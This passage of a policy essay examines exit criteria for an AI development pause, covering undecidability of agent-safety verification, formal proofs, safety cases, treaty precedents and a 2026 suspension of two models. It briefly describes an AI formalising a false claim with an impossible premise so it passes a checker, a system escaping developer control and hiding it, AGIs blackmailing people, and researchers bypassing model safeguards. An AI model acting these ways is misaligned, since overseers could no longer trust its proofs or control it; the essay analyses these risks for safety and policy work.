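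For example, a program could first run another program, P, and then launch a missile if P ever finishes. Any algorithm that could determine whether the combined program was dangerous could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every P.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI, with unusual definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve. The paper proves that no system can be all three.

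The simplest version of the proof uses a program, G, that asks the AI whether G will eventually stop. G runs forever if the AI answers yes and stops immediately if it gives any other answer. A safe AI therefore can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false. This means that G does stop, and anyone who trusts the AI can work this out in a couple of lines, even though the AI can never solve the problem itself.

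This result has little to do with catastrophe, because "safe" here is a standard for truthful answers, and a system could meet it while building a weapon. The limitation on AGI is also mild. People have similar blind spots. Nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", although an onlooker can. A machine that matched people at everything except puzzles about itself would count as an AGI for almost any practical purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that real deployments could use looser definitions, though they prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers.

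In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which safety can be any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem therefore applies directly. He argues that limiting the hardware to a finite size does not make universal verification possible. A particular finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, but no algorithm can identify every safety statement that holds for all finite systems.

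His more worrying result is that no general algorithm can determine whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe in its next version, even if somebody has verified the current one. He adds that a second AGI could not solve this by supervising the first, because it would need verifying too. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped evolving, and that such a system is therefore no longer general.

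*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, November 2026) is about the kind of AI agent that people already use, a language model that can run programs on a computer. Franco and Gershenson start with a program that everyone agrees is dangerous. They call an agent safe if it never runs that program or any other that behaves identically. Their proof uses an agent that, much like the missile program above, runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs the dangerous one. No algorithm can predict in every case whether such an agent will do harm. For any proposed predictor, they can also construct an agent that it always gets wrong.

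If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable. But Franco and Gershenson show that it is PSPACE-complete, and every known general method for solving such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. They also find that agents proven safe individually can be unsafe together. A regulator therefore could not clear a team of agents by clearing each member, and companies now run agents in large teams.

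### Designing a system so that a proof exists

Omohundro has a good answer to Rice's theorem. Engineers can design particular programs so that proofs about them are possible, so he doesn't need to verify every possible program. Mathematicians similarly prove particular theorems, although no algorithm can settle every mathematical statement. Programmers designed seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, this way and proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires.

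One acceptable system is enough to end a pause, so these theorems don't show that the exit criterion is impossible to meet. Franco and Gershenson use deliberately perverse agents to show that no checker can always give an answer and always be right. A checker can still be reliable if it rejects everything it can't prove safe, though it will also reject some harmless programs.

The same answer works, up to a point, for systems that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed checker accepts a new version only with a proof that it meets the specification and cannot bypass the checker. If the first version passes, then by induction every later version does too, however long the system keeps learning and changing. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far if he means that no individual evolving system can have a lasting certificate. For example, a program that changes its greeting every morning has evolving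 behaviour, but we can easily prove that it never sends an email.

He does discuss proof-carrying code, and argues that any such method must give up some generality, speed or exactness. That seems right. A self-improving AGI whose changes had to pass a proof checker would have to abandon safe improvements that it couldn't prove safe, and a rival without a checker might overtake it. Whether the loss would be large or trivial is an open question that the theorems can't settle.

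The difficulty of specifying correct behaviour for a general system is a more serious obstacle to a proof of safety than Rice's theorem. The designers of seL4 could write down what a kernel should do, but an AGI is supposed to handle tasks its makers never thought of, in a world full of people and other machines. They can't list the correct behaviour for each task. They could prove that the AGI obeys narrow prohibitions, but proving that it obeys a general prohibition on harm would again depend on the world model and its unknown δ.

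### What had improved by late 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect rapid progress on proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Each formal verification project used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Verifying seL4, for example, took about 20 person-years.

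The properties are useful but modest. One type of proof shows that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is evidence that AI can secure the computers on which dangerous models run, but it falls far short of proving that the models themselves are safe.

Because proofs now take less effort to produce, bad specifications have also become a more pressing problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a checker would correctly accept the proof.

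This is not a rare accident. When researchers had frontier AI systems write formal models of real software, the results scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have some interest in experts being needed, but these figures come from other researchers. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the same theorem as the accompanying paper. A company that wanted a pause to end would have a strong incentive to choose a specification its system could meet, so somebody independent would have to read the specification as well as run the checker.

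Mechanistic interpretability has gone less well. Extracting an algorithm from a network requires something close to a complete explanation of how the network works, and two leading teams have stopped making that their priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, but were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

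Neither team has shown that a complete explanation is impossible. Lindsey partly blames urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic needs other ways to monitor them now. A long pause would relieve some of that pressure and might let researchers return to seeking a complete explanation. Currently, though, no method works for step 2 of the 2023 plan on a frontier model.

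That leaves Omohundro's gatekeeper, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network. It would suit a DNA machine or a power station, where engineers can list the permitted actions. But he says the designs he has in mind for a secure world require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that is in place to be the most dangerous. A gatekeeper would also work poorly for an AI whose main output is advice. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and nobody knows how to write a specification for advice that is safe to follow.

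## Could a weaker standard end a pause, and who would decide?

If ending a pause requires proof that a general system will never do harm, the pause may be permanent. Governments could settle for less, such as agreement among experts, a good record in tests, or a set number of years. Finke compares seven options in his paper on how AI agreements should end, a subject he thinks has had little attention. He assumes that NATO's members and China have capped training compute, and that they would raise the cap in steps rather than abolish it at once.

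### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke judges each option by four tests:

- accuracy: whether the condition holds only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and other people try to keep it out of reach;
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the condition holds;
- sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to change their minds that they would sign the agreement and stay in it;
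- precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. In that case, he thinks accuracy should probably count most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
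| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

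(For an agreement with no exit condition, his text grades precedent as low, although his table has medium.)

Progress in preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. A rule that development may resume after a period without serious AI incidents does at least as well on the other three tests, so the choice between the two depends on accuracy. The incident rule's "medium" grade for accuracy seems too high. During a pause, people would use only the weaker systems the cap allows, so ten years without a serious incident would be poor evidence about stronger systems, as Finke himself points out. Anybody who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an incident.

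"Preparedness" includes alignment research, interpretability and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. Expert consensus and provable guarantees also come under it, so neither is graded separately. The shared grades don't fit proofs well. A proof's verifiability should be graded above "medium" because a program can check it, but its accuracy should be graded lower because a valid proof from a bad specification could leave the danger in place.

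Many AI developers treat provable safety as intractable, so Finke also describes two conditions drawn from current practice. One would require a complete and intelligible account of the internal features that produce a model's outputs, which nobody has managed for a frontier model. The other would require a capable system to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. He cites a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none of them defeated the safeguards on all ten test questions. The system would have met a condition based on that private trial, but when the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten questions within five days.

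With expert consensus, the problem is deciding what to ask the experts. Governments could have a council estimate the chance of human extinction over a period such as 25 years, with and without the agreement, and end the agreement if it made little difference to that risk. (Finke's rule as printed would end the agreement when it *was* lowering the risk, which is presumably a slip.) But a government might care more about unemployment than the council did, or be willing to accept more risk, and would then resent being bound by the council's answer.

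Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. These solutions would be much easier to verify, but the list would have to be complete. AI now solves well-posed problems quickly (the Riemann hypothesis was on the Millennium list), so companies might finish a safety list before anybody noticed what was missing.

### Does Aguirre want AGI never to be built?

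Finke overstates the position of Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, by citing him as an example of people who want no exit condition and believe certain levels of AI should never exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to "close the gates" to superhuman general AI, but he argues that humanity can wait until building it is safe and beneficial, preferably provably so. The last step of his plan allows a new UN agency to raise the compute limit if it considers this safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". The agency could still shut down advanced systems afterwards.

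Aguirre is therefore much closer to PauseAI than to Stop AI. He proposes an exit criterion and an international body to apply it, though the criterion might be impossible to meet. The phrase "at say" leaves the agency some room to accept less than a proof. He also thinks humanity as a whole should decide, but he doesn't explain how it would vote.

### What arms and environmental treaties do instead

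Finke surveyed the main treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None contains a criterion that would end the treaty altogether once met. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had no end date but let either party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that threatened its supreme interests, and the US did so in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other countries still dispute whether it legally left.

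A treaty that ended when scientists judged superintelligence safe would therefore be new. The lack of precedent is weaker evidence against such a treaty than it might seem, because most older treaties had no use for an exit criterion. Nobody expects anthrax bombs to become safe, so the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention had no reason to plan for that. Domestic regulation is probably a better precedent. Regulators prohibit the sale of new medicines by default, then lift the prohibition for those that pass review.

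Even a treaty with no exit condition need not be permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if all of them consent. But a single government could then keep the ban in force after every other government had concluded that the danger was over.

Finke's own proposal is also modeled on a case from the treaty survey. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them mainly to research, because they didn't yet know which measures to take. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so he would impose the limits immediately and decide later on the conditions for lifting them.

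### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and they would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

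Whether a halt continues or ends by default matters more than its length. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until the US and China both agree to lift it. As Finke words his proposal, the halt seems to lapse unless the signatories agree on something. If two governments each had an independent 70% chance of favouring resumption, development would resume only 49% of the time under MIRI's rule. If both had to agree to continue the halt instead, development would resume 91% of the time, because both would still see a danger only 9% of the time.

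A fixed term therefore protects well against a pause that never ends, but poorly against one that ends too early. A government that wanted to race could reject every condition the organisation proposed and wait for the agreement to expire. Companies could also spend the five years preparing for a burst of development, which is why Finke gives time limits a low grade for accuracy. He suggests that a subset of signatories could approve the next phase, so that one holdout couldn't block it, but the signatories would first have to agree on who belonged to that subset.

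He would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause.

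### Can anyone show that a superintelligence is safe before building it?

All these procedures assume that there can be evidence a system is safe before it is built. That assumption may not hold if, as Dean Ball worries about the 2025 Statement, a prohibition would block the research needed to lift it.

Max Tegmark defends the Statement's rule by analogy with drug approval. A company can't sell a new drug until it has persuaded a regulator that the drug is safe enough, and the company has to find the evidence. Hardly anyone calls this a ban on medicine, so the analogy is a good answer to people who think any demand for prior evidence is a disguised ban.

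The drug-approval analogy doesn't fully answer Ball, though, because regulators let companies make a drug before it is approved and test it on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on larger groups. If the drug turns out to be poisonous, the harm is limited to the people in the trial, but the harm from a failed trial of a superintelligence might have no such limit. For the analogy to work, AI developers would need an equivalent of the small early trial, and the obvious candidate is a system only slightly more capable than those already known to be safe.

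In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues explain how a developer could make a safety case for each such system. The developer can argue that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues also consider relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. A regulator could demand a new safety case before each increase in the compute cap, and refuse the increase if the case was weak.

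Taking smaller steps toward superintelligence reduces the total risk as long as the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. Suppose developers get there in 20 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the safety case failed to foresee. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If they halve the size of the steps, and the risk of each falls to a quarter because each new system is more similar to the previous one, the total over 40 steps is about 10%.

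Staged scaling would fail if most of the danger were at a single threshold, such as the first system able to escape its developers' control and hide the fact. However small the steps, one would still cross the threshold, and all the evidence for taking it would come from systems below it. An argument from inability would no longer work at that step, so the developer would have to rely on control or trustworthiness without having tested either against a system that could defeat it. Staged scaling therefore answers Ball's objection for most of the path, but may not answer it for the most dangerous step.

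### A slow climb to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for a climb of this kind. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030, according to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in the launch post for *AI 2040*. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together. (Larsen also co-wrote the 2024 paper on safety cases.)

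Daniel Kokotajlo's principles for the plan, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, include total research transparency and a prohibition on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI automates AI research. Frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Publishing this research would help with Ball's problem, because outside scientists could study each generation of systems before the next one existed. They could also challenge a company's safety case using the same information the company had, which they can't do now.

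However, the plan doesn't remove the threshold, and a scenario in which it works isn't evidence that it would work. The AI Futures Project openly describes the deal as a recommendation and only its later effects as predictions.

The plan also relies on governments to settle disputes about what is safe. It envisages a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries can destroy each other's AI hardware. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique, argues that the plan has no adequate procedure for settling a disagreement before anyone uses that threat, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also argues that decisions weighted by bargaining power are unlikely to be wise, though this applies to nearly every international body, including MIRI's proposed Council. The lack of an adequate procedure is the more serious objection,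 because a safety case is rarely beyond dispute, and two rivals with different evidence and interests would have to judge dozens of them.

Some of the people who wrote the plan would also accept a resumption for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to reach a deal with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks the US should resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This exit criterion would be quite easy to meet, but meeting it would show only that diplomacy had failed.

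Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that arrangement, the developer decides when to stop and when to start again, although it has the most to gain from continuing.

A single government could decide when to end a pause more easily than an international body could. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. It argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The US government could lift its limits without China's agreement, but the next administration could lift them just as easily for political reasons.

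### Could politics keep a pause going?

Matthew Barnett worries about the opposite failure, in which a pause continues after it has served its purpose. He cites some moratoria that were soon lifted, but also others that became law. The nuclear powers paused testing in 1958, and the 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere. Many countries have also turned early moratoria on human cloning into lasting bans, and he thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift them.

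Both precedents show that a temporary halt can become permanent, but in each case the reason for the halt has lasted too. Fallout is still harmful, and most people still object to cloning humans. There was also less demand for what they prohibited than there is for AI. The 1963 treaty left the nuclear powers free to test underground, and few companies ever expected to make money from cloned people. A pause on AI would face constant pressure from some of the world's most valuable companies, which makes Barnett's outcome less likely. However, a public frightened by a serious accident might resist that pressure for a long time.

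Cheaper computing would also gradually weaken a long ban. Aguirre calculates that a good consumer graphics card would need about 1,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If such cards doubled in speed every two years, a card bought 20 years later could do it in about a year. Better algorithms would shorten that further. He concedes that a compute limit would gradually apply to smaller clusters and perhaps single chips, that governments might have to lower the limit, and that it could eventually become irrelevant.

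This is a strong reason to doubt that a compute cap could last for centuries, but it is a weaker reply to Barnett than it seems. Governments might respond to cheaper computing by tightening the rules and watching more people, which would make the pause more intrusive rather than shorter. If they didn't, development would resume in secret among the people least inclined to write a safety case.

### The suspension of June 2026

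In one recent case, a government stopped people from using frontier models and then relented. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the US. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

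Major news organisations confirm the outline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026, Fortune) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. The administration let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026, Fox Business) reports that it lifted them after a review by the Commerce Department.

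The government seems to have ordered the suspension without publishing a condition for ending it. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code that exploited one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same, though it had an interest in that result.

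To resolve the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it isn't clear which, if any, the government required.

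The government accepted a fix for a known fault plus closer supervision, which fell well short of a guarantee. The scientists at Asilomar similarly accepted precautions without proof of safety. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such attacks. If officials had insisted on complete resistance, the models might still be unavailable.

The episode also shows how much can depend on who decides. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had called the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is not the same as showing that it was safe. Governments also had no agreed standard for when to act on such a fault, as Anthropic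 complained.

One 18-day halt is weak evidence about a pause on AGI, though. The order restricted the use of two finished models, and Anthropic could continue training new ones. The fault was specific, so engineers could fix it and officials could check the repair. One government made the decision and didn't need China's consent. The case makes it harder to argue that governments never lift restrictions on AI, but officials deciding whether to allow the first superintelligence would have no list of known faults to check.
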